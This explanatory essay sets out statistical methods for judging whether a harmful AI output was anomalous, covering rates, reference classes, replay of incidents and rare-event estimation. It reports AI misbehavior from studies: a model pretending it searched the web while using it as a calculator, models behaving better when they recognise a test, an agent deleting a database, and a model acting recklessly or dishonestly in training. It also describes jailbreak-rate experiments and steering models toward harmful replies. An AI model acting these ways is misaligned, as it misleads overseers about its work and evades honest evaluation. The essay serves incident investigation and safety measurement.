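# Baselines for judging whether an AI incident was anomalous

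## What does it mean to call a harmful AI output anomalous?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behavior caused or contributed to harm. For example, a chatbot may give a parent the wrong drug dose for a child, or a coding agent (a language model with permission to run commands) may delete a company's database. A developer, regulator or expert witness investigating the incident has to work out whether the system often behaves this way, does so only in certain situations, or departed from its normal behavior. The remedy depends on the answer, because a developer can fix a frequent behavior only by changing the system, while a true departure means that something changed and somebody should find out what.

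To judge whether a harmful output was anomalous, an investigator needs a baseline, which is the rate at which the behavior occurs in a stated set of comparable situations. Epidemiologists, accident investigators and factory statisticians developed most of the relevant methods long before chatbots existed. Language models add a complication because they can give different answers to the same prompt.

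### One input, many outputs

A large language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token that could come next, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. When a setting called temperature is zero, the software always picks the most likely token. Higher temperatures give unlikely tokens more of a chance. A number called the seed starts the random draw. Early tokens strongly influence the rest of the reply. A reply that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure" tends to continue as an answer.

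*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested how much a model's replies to the same harmful request vary. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five seeds. Another model then labeled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests drew more than one kind of reply. One request for harmful instructions drew three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full ones. Even at temperature zero, the label changed between seeds for 5 to 12 percent of requests, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the chips' arithmetic and to inconsistent labeling. The labeling is a weakness of the study, since the results depend on which model does it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests with mixed replies was 32 percent with one labeling model and 27 percent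 with another. All four tested models are also far smaller than today's flagship systems, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for those systems, though they sample their outputs too.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a fixed input produces a given behavior each time an output is sampled. The paper reports many inputs for which this probability was above zero but below 1 percent. Some of those inputs produced refusals nearly every time.

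Take an input with an elicitation probability of 0.001. Someone who sends it once will almost certainly see nothing wrong. If 1,000 people send it, the chance that at least one of them gets the harmful output is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. For a mixed set of inputs with elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

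A harmful output that does not recur on a second try may still be something the system produces regularly. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, makes the same point about tests before release. If a model refuses in a one-sample test, the result doesn't show whether it would refuse every time or occasionally comply under repeated sampling.

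### Rates, and what scale does to them

The rate of a behavior is the number of times it occurred divided by the number of occasions on which it could have occurred, which epidemiologists call the exposure. Without the exposure, a count of harms can't be interpreted, as Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*.

People disagree about which events to count in the numerator. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also accepts near misses, in which luck or a safeguard prevented harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsettled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count when a single model's failures reach many people through many separate products.

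It is cleaner to base a baseline on counts of the behavior than on counts of the harm. A system may give the same wrong dose to a pharmacist, who spots the error, and to a parent, who doesn't. Only the parent's case is an incident, even though the system behaved the same way both times.

The rate of harmful outputs can be measured per conversation, per reply or per user, and each gives a different figure. If the average conversation contains ten replies, one harmful output per million conversations is one per ten million replies. Either figure is fine, but one system's rate per conversation can't be compared directly with another's rate per reply.

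Now suppose that an assistant handles 100 million conversations a day and produces some harmful output in one conversation per million:

100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 100.

That is about 100 harmful conversations a day, or about 36,500 a year, from a system that is working exactly as it did on the day of its release. If a newspaper reports one of them, the report is almost no evidence about whether the system malfunctioned, because at least one harmful conversation was practically certain that day whether the system was working normally or a fault had tripled the number to 300. The total number of such conversations could be evidence of a malfunction, but a single report does not include that number.

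This reasoning depends on the rate, so developers can't rely on it without justifying the rate they claim. If the developer had claimed one harmful output per *trillion* conversations, the expected number over a whole year would be about 0.04, and one confirmed incident would be a good reason to doubt the claim. A low rate also doesn't make the harm small if it still affects a hundred people a day.

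### Three claims in one word

Calling an output anomalous may mean that it is rare across all use, rare in the kind of situation where it occurred, or different from how the system behaved before. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may be of little use in judging the others.

Suppose that in each of the 100 harmful conversations, the assistant agreed with a user's false belief that the neighbors are poisoning the water, and that 90 of them were among the day's 120 very long conversations in which the user voiced a belief of this sort. (The figures are invented.) The rate of harmful outputs is then 75 percent in those 120 conversations and about one in ten million everywhere else, compared with one per million across all 100 million conversations that day.

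An incident from one of the long conversations is therefore extremely rare in the first sense but typical in the second. Using the same logs, a company spokesperson could correctly call it a one-in-a-million event, and a critic could correctly reply that the assistant does this three times out of four.

Neither figure shows whether anything changed. If the rate in long conversations has been 75 percent ever since release, the incident did not depart from normal behavior, however shocking it looked. If that rate was 5 percent until an update last week, the incident belongs to a new pattern. In the second case, the overall rate would have risen from 16 to 100 per hundred million conversations, but a dashboard that rounds to the nearest thousandth of a percent would show both as zero.

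Larsen's experiment has a milder version of the same split. Llama 3.1 8B complied fully in 5.9 percent of all its replies, but in 45.9 percent of its replies to requests for copyrighted material. Larsen sorted the requests into categories afterwards by keyword, so the boundaries are rough, but the gap is large. Jones and colleagues likewise observe that the risk is often concentrated in the inputs with the highest elicitation probabilities. An overall rate of one per million could mean that every conversation carries a one-in-a-million risk, or that 100 conversations a day are certain to go wrong and the rest are safe. An investigator who has only the average rate cannot tell which is the case.

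### Choosing the comparison class

The 75 percent figure depends on the choice to group conversations by their length and by what the user believed. Grouping by length alone might have given a much lower number. The comparison class is the set of situations chosen as comparable to the incident. Philosophers call it the reference class and have argued about how to choose one since the nineteenth century.

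In 1866 the logician John Venn illustrated the problem with life insurance. John Smith belongs to many groups, such as people living in India and people with consumption, and each group has its own death rate. Venn argued that none of these rates is Smith's own, because statistics describe groups rather than individuals. He still thought the insurer should prefer the group that resembles Smith in as many respects as possible, provided it has enough people to give usable statistics. Hans Reichenbach later turned nearly the same advice into a rule, which was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. In 2007 Alan Hájek argued that the problem affects every major interpretation of probability. He proposed treating probability as conditional from the start, so that an event has a probability only relative to a class.

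Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, use an example from the literature on legal proof to show how sharply reference classes can conflict. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Ten of the 1,000 are former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Scout there, so the class that fits him best contains nobody else. The probability that he sneaked in is 99 percent based on the whole crowd, 10 percent based on the Scouts and 33 percent based on the Canadians.

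In this example, nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so the one person in both groups must have paid. We can't get that answer from a payment rate. Investigators of AI incidents sometimes have similarly direct evidence, such as a log entry showing that a search tool returned corrupted text just before the harmful reply. Such evidence is more useful than any choice of reference class.

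Usually there is no such fact and the class matters. If it is too wide, it hides the trigger: the 120 long conversations vanish among 100 million. If it is too narrow, it contains only the incident, and the rate is one out of one, 100 percent, which is useless. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) traces incidents to the design of the system, the context in which it ran and the demands of the task. All three give the investigator things to hold fixed or let vary, among them:

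- Model version. Pooling conversations from before and after an update gives the average of two systems, possibly a rate that neither ever had.
- System prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. Two companies can run the same model under different instructions and get different behavior from it.
- Tools, such as web search, email or a command line. The denominator for "deleted a database" should leave out all the conversations in which the model had no database to delete.
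- Conversation length. Long conversations contain more replies and so more chances to fail. At a constant risk of one in 10,000 per reply, a conversation with one reply fails 0.01 percent of the time and one with 200 replies fails about 2 percent of the time, without length making any single reply more dangerous.
- User group, for instance minors, people in a mental health crisis or professionals. Often the developer does not know who is in which.

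There is no formula for choosing the right combination. Choosing the class before computing the rate helps, because an investigator who tries twenty groupings will probably find one that makes the incident look routine and another that makes it look highly unusual. Reporting several classes, from wide to narrow, also helps because it shows readers where the rate jumps.

Roth and Tolbert argue that with a lot of data, disagreement between two predictive models can be reduced. If the models disagree about many cases, the outcomes of those cases will show that at least one model is wrong, and the models can then be corrected and checked again. They are clear that this does not resolve the ambiguity Venn found in the single case. Unlike Venn's insurer, who has only one John Smith, an AI investigator with the right records can often run the same conversation a thousand more times.

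### Ordinary variation and real change

Even in a well-chosen class, the number of harmful conversations varies by chance from day to day. If an assistant averages 100 a day, and each conversation goes wrong independently of the others, the standard deviation of the daily count is the square root of 100, or 10. The count will then fall between 80 and 120 on about 95 days in 100. A rise from 93 on Monday to 111 on Tuesday needs no explanation beyond chance, and a team that looks for one will waste its time or, worse, settle on a false cause.

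Walter Shewhart developed the distinction between common-cause and special-cause variation at Bell Labs in the 1920s for factory production, and the statistician W. Edwards Deming applied it to management. Common-cause variation is what a stable process produces by itself. Special-cause variation comes from an identifiable change, such as a worn tool or a bad batch of metal in a factory, or a new model version or an edited system prompt in an AI system. Shewhart's control charts, which plot a process over time between calculated limits, help tell the two apart.

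Deming warned especially against treating the first kind as if it were the second, which he called tampering. Suppose a machine misses its target by a random amount each time, and an operator adjusts the setting after each piece to offset the last miss. Each new piece is then off by its own random error minus the previous one, so the adjustments double the variance and make the product worse.

A developer who rewrites the system prompt after every embarrassing output runs a similar risk. The analogy is loose, because a prompt edit is not a numerical offset and a good one may lower the rate of such outputs for everyone. But one bad output is still poor evidence about which edit to make, and each edit starts a new process whose baseline nobody has measured yet.

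An output is anomalous in the third sense, a departure from earlier behavior, if it has a special cause. Reading the output will rarely reveal whether it does, because a faulty update can produce the same harmful reply that a stable system gives once in a million conversations. Harm from a common cause, one that is part of the stable process, can still be unacceptable. If a stable process harms 100 people a day, the fault lies in the process, and investigating what went wrong on a particular day will not find it.

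The special cause may also be outside the model. If a video teaches half a million people the same trick prompt, the count of harmful outputs will rise sharply even though the model, its instructions and its tools haven't changed. The conversations are then no longer independent, and the range of 80 to 120 no longer describes an ordinary day.

### How much a sample can rule out

The examples so far took their rates as given, but real rates are estimated from samples, which give a range of plausible values. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 percent of repeated samples. Larsen found mixed replies for 18.4 percent of the 876 requests sent to Gemma 3 12B, with an interval from 16.0 to 21.1 percent. Smaller samples give wider intervals. One harmful output in 20 runs suggests a rate of 5 percent, but the interval runs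 from about 0.1 to 25 percent, so harmful outputs could be rare or common.

Such a count should exclude the incident under investigation. It came to the investigator's attention because it was harmful, so including it biases the estimate upward, severely when the sample is small.

Very often the sample contains no harmful outputs. Surgeons have long had the same problem. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded those who boasted of operations without complications that complications could still occur. It recommended a formula, credited to Hanley and now known as the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n trials, and n is above 30, the upper 95 percent limit on its probability is roughly 3/n.

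The derivation is short, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives its main step. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. Taking logarithms of both sides then gives np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.

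For an assistant with 100 million conversations a day, the rule has uncomfortable consequences:

| Clean trials | Upper 95% limit on the rate | Harmful conversations a day still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 100 |

A developer who runs 1,000 test conversations without a failure can reasonably rule out a failure rate of 1 percent, but ruling out a rate above one per million takes three million conversations without a failure.

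The rule also rests on conditions that AI testing does not always meet. It assumes that trials are independent. Broadwater, who uses the same kind of model for repeated outputs, cautions that shared server conditions may correlate them, which would make the calculated uncertainty too small. The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, tells them to check how thorough the detection was in any report of zero events, as well as how many patients there were and for how long. If an automated filter catches only half of the harmful outputs, n trials with no detected harm support a limit of 6/n.

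Drug-safety specialists also apply the rule within subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and the comparison-class problem arises again there. None of the 15 self-harm requests in Larsen's set fell below the threshold for stable replies, but by the exact formula, up to 18 percent of such requests could still be unstable. Similarly, a developer might have 10,000 test conversations with no failures, only 12 of them very long. With 95 percent confidence, the failure rate is below 0.03 percent over the whole set, but for the long conversations it could be as high as 22 percent.

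## What happens when the same situation is run again?

Investigators can't conclude much from twelve very long test conversations, but after an actual incident they may have a record of the conversation that went wrong, which is more useful. Replay means running the system many times from the recorded state that preceded the incident. If the harmful output returns in a third of the runs, it was typical of that situation. If it doesn't return in 10,000 runs, either it was very rare in that situation or it depended on something the replay left out.

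### From a record to a rate

Suppose a parent asks an assistant how much fever medicine to give a small child. The assistant searches the web, opens a page that lists adult doses, and recommends an adult dose. To replay this, an investigator would:

1. Load the same version of the model. The product's name doesn't identify it, since a developer can update the model without renaming the product.
2. Restore the system prompt and whatever else the software put in front of the model, such as stored facts about the user. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, point out that a change in this hidden material makes it a different model call, even if the user's visible request is the same.
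3. Restore the conversation up to the harmful reply and delete everything after it.
4. Put the tools back in the state they were in, so that the search returns the same page with the same text.
5. Use the original temperature and other sampling settings, with a new seed for each run. Reusing one seed could give the same reply a thousand times, which amounts to one observation.
6. Generate the reply many times, label each one by a rule chosen in advance, and count the harmful ones.

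Say that 30 of 1,000 replays recommend an adult dose. The estimated rate is 3 percent, and the exact 95 percent interval runs from about 2.0 to 4.3 percent. Say also that logs of real traffic show this kind of situation arising once in 100,000 conversations. Multiplying the two gives

0.03 × 1/100,000 = 3 in 10 million conversations.

With 100 million conversations a day, that is about 1,000 such situations and 30 wrong doses a day.

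The 3 percent is the system's failure rate in this one situation. Most parents in the same position would have received a safe answer, but about one in 33 would not, so the incident was not a fluke. Even so, there is a 74 percent chance that ten reruns would show nothing wrong. The 1 in 100,000 depends on what users ask and what the web returns, so reruns cannot measure it. Multiplying the two rates gives this situation's contribution to the overall rate of wrong doses, which is higher if other situations produce them too.

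Multiplying the numbers also assumes that the recorded conversation is representative of its class. This is doubtful, because the riskiest conversations are the most likely to become incidents. If nine in ten conversations in the class carried no risk and the rest each carried a 3 percent risk, the class average would be 0.3 percent, but every incident would come from the risky tenth. The investigator should therefore also replay a sample of the other conversations in the class.

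Labeling errors matter more when the behavior is rare. An automatic grader that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless replies would produce about ten false alarms in 1,000 runs. If it flagged 30 replies in total, about a third would be false alarms. A person can easily read those 30, but finding the harmful replies that the grader missed takes longer because it means searching the other 970.

### Where to start

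A harmful reply late in a conversation may follow from something the model wrote earlier. Suppose the assistant mistook the patient for an adult in its third reply and gave the wrong dose in its tenth. Restarting just before the tenth reply might produce the wrong dose 60 percent of the time, and restarting just before the third might produce it 3 percent of the time. Both figures would be right, because the higher one measures how reliably the harm follows once the mistake is in the conversation, while the lower one also includes the chance of making the mistake.

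An investigator who reports only the higher figure makes the system look worse than it was when the parent started typing. But if the run restarts earlier, it may not repeat the replies that the parent's later messages responded to, so a person or another model has to play the parent from that point on.

OpenAI researchers have used the simpler version on a large scale to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They took real ChatGPT conversations, kept everything up to a user's message, and had a model generate only the next reply. In early experiments, simulating several more turns did not improve the predictions much. That finding is about averages over all traffic, so it is weaker evidence about an incident that built up over fifty turns.

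### What gets in the way

Even a complete record will not always reproduce the same words. Larsen attributed some of the variation at temperature zero to rounding, and other researchers have traced the source of these rounding differences. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds long lists of numbers. Because the chip rounds after each addition, a different order gives a slightly different sum. If two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely next token, that difference can change which one the model picks.

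Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), identified the main reason for the variation as changing server load, which changes the batch size. According to a forum summary of the lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different texts. After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 runs gave the same text. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building this approach into SGLang, the group's software for running models. People who run a model on their own machines can therefore repeat a run exactly. Customers of a commercial service can't choose whose requests share their batch, and Hydari and Iqbal note that providers may promise only their best effort even when they let customers set a seed.

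When an investigator is estimating a rate, failing to reproduce the exact words usually matters little, because the estimate only requires the same probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities shifted between chips and batch sizes. The effect was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. But even a tiny shift can be a large fraction of a probability of 0.001, so running the replay at two or three batch sizes to see whether the count changes is a useful check.

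A replay environment that differs from the real one can cause much larger errors. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the worst prediction concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The model and the inputs now matched, so any remaining gap must have come from the environment or from chance. Most of the largest errors came from the environment, and without that difference the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that their replays used different sampling software from the live product, a difference they have since removed.

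If the wrong-dose replay had an error of that size, the true rate could be 63 percent rather than the measured 3 percent. Investigators can guard against this in the same way, by first replaying ordinary conversations in which the behavior has a known rate. If the replays don't reproduce that rate, investigators can't trust the measured rate for the incident either.

Tools make the environment harder to rebuild. A web page may have changed since the incident, or the agent may have deleted a database. Hydari and Iqbal recommend saved snapshots and recorded tool results. These work as long as the replayed agent takes the same steps as the original. If it runs a different search or opens a different file, the record won't contain the result. Running the agent on live systems would provide the result, but could cause the harm again.

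Williams and colleagues had a second model make up the missing tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services. The researchers then showed a third model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. When the second model had none of the extra material, the third model picked the simulated continuation 11.6 percent of the time. When it had all of it, the figure was 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give. A human expert in the codebase might still see the difference, because the judge was a language model and the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator against it.

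If the harmful action followed a message from another company's agent, the investigator can reuse that message in each rerun or run the other agent again too. Reusing the message shows how often the system does harm after receiving it, while running both agents shows how often their interaction leads to harm. The second option requires access to both agents, and either may have changed since the incident.

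Developers retire old models, and an outside investigator may then be able to test only the successor, which is a different system. If the successor does not misbehave when the situation is run again, that is evidence about whether the danger has passed, but only weak evidence about what the old model did. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so replaying a case of it on the preceding model could have suggested that the behavior hardly existed. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, the rates of 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI tracked rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

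A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it does in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own runs came from tests. It classified 99 to 100 percent of traditional test runs as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. Replayed conversations scored within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on this measure and on two others that were based on what the model wrote in its reasoning. This is a good reason to replay the actual record instead of writing a prompt that resembles it. The reasoning-based measures would miss a model that noticed the replay but did not mention it there.

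### Finding the trigger

Once a replay reproduces the harmful output at a steady rate, the investigator can change one element at a time and count again. For the wrong dose, the results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| What changed | Wrong doses in 1,000 runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 2.0–4.3% |
| Parent's question reworded | 34 | 2.4–4.7% |
| Earlier conversation removed | 27 | 1.8–3.9% |
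| Instruction to be brief removed | 11 | 0.5–2.0% |
| Web page replaced with one on children's doses | 2 | 0.02–0.7% |

The web page matters most. The instruction to be brief seems to contribute, perhaps because a short answer leaves out the question about the child's weight. The earlier conversation makes no clear difference.

The reworded question is a control that shows how much the rate varies when nothing relevant has changed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a model to paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each and estimated the probability of a harmful reply to every version. For some requests, harmless-looking changes of wording shifted that probability by several orders of magnitude. The estimate for the model Phi-4 on one request about spreading xenophobia rose from about one in a million to 19 percent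 with the most dangerous of the 25 paraphrases, which overstates the effect of a typical rewording. Still, an investigator who removes one sentence and sees the rate drop can't be sure that the sentence's content was responsible. Testing several rewordings that keep the content would show whether any change of words has the same effect.

Changing one element at a time also misses causes when either one is enough on its own. If a stored note called the patient an adult, replacing only the web page or removing only the note might leave the rate at 3 percent, and only changing both would reveal their effect. Investigators should therefore test elements in pairs when they plausibly have the same effect.

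An investigator who tests 20 irrelevant elements at the usual 5 percent threshold should expect one to look like a trigger by chance, and so should repeat any promising result with fresh runs. It also helps to insert the adult-dose page into conversations that went well. If wrong doses then appear, the page can cause them in conversations other than the one where the investigator found it.

### Forecasting the worst input

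A replay estimates the elicitation probability of an input x. In symbols, with D(x) for the distribution of the model's outputs and B(o) equal to 1 if an output o shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't, this is

p(x) = P(B(o) = 1), with o drawn from D(x).

p(x) depends on both the input and the system. Raising the temperature changes D(x), so it may change p(x) even when the input stays the same.

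An input with a high elicitation probability may look like proof that something broke. But heavy traffic contains strange inputs, and the worst of 90,000 will usually be worse than the worst of 900. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast how much worse. They define Q(n) as the elicitation probability that only one input in n reaches:

P(p(x) ≥ Q(n)) = 1/n.

A developer who has tested 900 inputs can't observe Q(90,000) directly. The method converts each elicitation probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reason to expect a straight line at the top end of many distributions:

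ln P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where a is negative.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. They set the left side to ln(1/n) and solve for the score that one input in n should reach, −(ln n + b)/a, then convert that score back into a probability.

In practice, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold, where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one input in n meets or exceeds. Suppose one input in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has at least 0.001. Then −ln Q(n) falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 5.2 and then 3.9, so one input in 10,000 should reach about 0.006 and one in 100,000 about 0.02.

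The researchers tested the method on generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes and models they tried, 72 percent of forecasts fell within that range, and 34 percent were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time.

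With an error of a factor of ten, a true 2 percent could be estimated as 0.2 or 20 percent, and an underestimate would give a developer false confidence. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other wordings of the same instructions. The models were Claude 3 and 3.5 versions from 2024, now several generations old, so the accuracy figures may not hold for current systems.

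The method also assumes that test inputs and real inputs come from the same distribution. Attackers who adapt their requests and new groups of users can both break that assumption. If the method forecast an elicitation probability of 2 percent for the worst input, and the incident's input turns out to have a probability of 90 percent, the method's usual error can't explain the gap. An investigator can then infer that either the tests didn't cover that kind of input or the system had changed since the tests.

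### Outputs too rare to count

Estimating a very low elicitation probability by plain replay takes many runs. If the probability is p, n runs produce about np harmful outputs, and the standard error is roughly 1/√(np) of the estimate, which is 32 percent with ten harmful outputs and 10 percent with a hundred. For an output with a probability of 1 in 100,000, getting ten takes about a million runs.

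Importance sampling reduces the number of replies needed to estimate the probability of a rare harmful output. The investigator draws replies from a second model, the proposal model, which produces the harmful output more often, and weights each harmful reply to correct for this. The weight is p(o)/q(o), where p(o) is the reply's probability under the original model and q(o) is its probability under the proposal model. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of replies drawn. Suppose the only harmful reply has a probability of 0.0001 under the original model and 0.2 under the proposal model. In 1,000 draws from the proposal model, it appears about 200 times, each time with a weight of 0.0005. The weights sum to about 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives about 0.0001, the probability under the original model. Plain sampling would probably have produced no harmful reply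 in 1,000 draws.

The correction works only for replies that the proposal model can produce. If the model practically never produces one kind of harmful reply, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error can't be detected from the sample.

Angell and colleagues built their proposal models by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activations to push it toward harmful replies. To keep these models close to the original model, they blended the two models' token probabilities or switched back to the original after the first few tokens. Their results from ordinary sampling, without steering, show why rare outputs matter. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

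Importance sampling used 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from 10,000 plain samples. Five hundred were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The comparison left out requests for which the plain samples contained nothing harmful, so it did not check the rarest cases, where the method would be most useful. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, too low to confirm with any feasible number of plain samples. Steering also requires the model's weights, which outside investigators of a commercial system rarely have.

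*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not use a proposal model. The method starts many replies in parallel and gives each an equal weight. It pauses at intervals to group the unfinished replies, using the model's internal activations early on and a harmfulness score later. It then copies replies in small groups and drops some from large ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. The final estimate is the sum of the harmful replies' weights. This estimate is right on average however the replies are grouped, but poor grouping makes it vary more between runs.

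In one test, a tiny story-writing model had a probability of about 1 in 80,000 of turning a story toxic. With 14,336 samples per run, the best versions of the method averaged within 5 percent of the reference value over 40 runs, while two methods with proposal models were off by 10 and 35 percent. These averages are limited evidence for ranking the methods, because the reference value rests on about 13 toxic stories in a million and, even for the best versions, single-run estimates had a standard deviation larger than the probability being estimated. The spread of the estimates is better evidence, and for the best versions it was about half that of the other two methods. The gain over plain sampling was about twofold.

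The method also helps if an inquiry widens its definition of harm halfway through. When Liu and colleagues loosened the toxicity threshold and reused the old samples, the error of Angell's method grew from 3 to 58 percent. The error of their own best versions stayed within about 3 percent, because those versions used only text from the original model.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of a rare event without access to the model's internals, by breaking the event into a series of less rare ones of increasing severity. If one reply in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, the probability of reaching the fifth is 1 in 100,000, and each step needs only a modest sample. The method requires a meaningful scale of severity, which exists for wrong doses but not for an event like deleting a database,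 which either happens or doesn't.

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, November 2026) is the broadest comparison of proposal models. The team drew 50 million short replies to each of 20 real user prompts from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and labeled all one billion for seven behaviors that a simple text search can detect, such as swearing. From these they chose 21 tasks in which the behavior's probability ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Each task had hundreds or more genuine examples, so they could check whether a method produced the same mix of examples as the original model. They also could count how many model runs the method took to build.

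No method produced faithful replies with little compute. Writing a system prompt that encourages the behavior took little compute, but the replies differed greatly from the genuine ones, and using more than about 100,000 model runs to search for a prompt hardly helped. Training the model on genuine examples gave more faithful replies but overtook prompting only after about a million runs, most of which went into finding the examples. Steering did badly on some behaviors. In one swearing task, the genuine replies were ordinary sentences with a swear word, while a steered reply was mostly strings of nonsense. The less faithful methods also gave less accurate estimates of the behavior's probability.

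The tasks are simple, and Xun and colleagues expected worse results on harder ones, which is what they found. The same small model directly encouraged suicide in about two of every 10,000 replies to the chosen prompt, and even with an explicit instruction, the behavior appeared in fewer than a tenth of replies. Prompting that takes little compute remained unfaithful on two models of around 30 billion parameters. For now, an investigator who has the compute for a million plain replays should run them, and treat an estimate from a proposal model as provisional until some plain sampling supports it.

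## How often does the system do this in real use?

In the fever-medicine example, the figure of once in 100,000 conversations had to come from the developer's logs. Logs can also give the overall rate of wrong doses, if someone can find them. To measure that rate, the developer has to define the behavior, draw a sample of conversations, label it and correct for labeling errors.

### What to count

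"States a dose above the maximum on the drug's label for this patient" is a better definition than "gives dangerous medical advice" because reviewers will usually agree on which replies qualify. It does leave out some harmful advice, such as a dose too low to work.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives a template with four blanks: who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. Its worked example concerns conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The analyst counts how many of these per year include the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them. If both the conversations (the exposure) and the chatbot's failures (the harm) double, more people are using the chatbot for this purpose, but the risk to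 each of them has not increased.

The developer also has to choose a unit to count, which may be a message, a conversation, a user or an agent run (one attempt at a task from start to finish). The choice affects the uncertainty as well as the rate. Forty harmful messages to one user in a crisis are related, so an analyst who treats them as independent observations will report an uncertainty interval that is much too narrow.

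### Drawing the sample

In a simple random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection, so the harmful share of the sample estimates the harmful share of all traffic. This method is inefficient when the behavior is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who reads 10,000 of them will find one on average, and has a 37 percent chance of finding none.

A stratified sample divides the traffic into groups, samples each one separately, and weights each group's rate by its share of the traffic. Suppose very long conversations make up 1 percent of traffic. Reviewers read 2,000 of them and find 40 harmful ones, then read 2,000 of the other conversations and find none. The estimated overall rate is

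0.01 × 40/2,000 + 0.99 × 0/2,000 = 2 in 10,000.

A simple random sample of 4,000 would have included about 40 long conversations and probably no more than one or two harmful ones. The actual sample gives a good estimate of the rate in long conversations but a poor estimate of the overall rate, because the rate in shorter conversations, where it found no harmful ones, could still be as high as 0.15 percent by the rule of three. Shorter conversations make up 99 percent of the traffic, so at that rate they would contain seven times as many harmful conversations as the long group.

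In 2026, Anthropic used this kind of weighting on the training records of its model Claude Mythos 5. Its researchers looked for episodes in which the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the environment was simulated. They sampled and graded episodes from families of tasks, then weighted the results by the number of episodes in each family. About 0.025 percent of all training episodes showed the behavior. In certain computer-use tasks, the rate fell from 0.65 percent early in training to 0.14 percent late in training.

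### A good detector and a bad count

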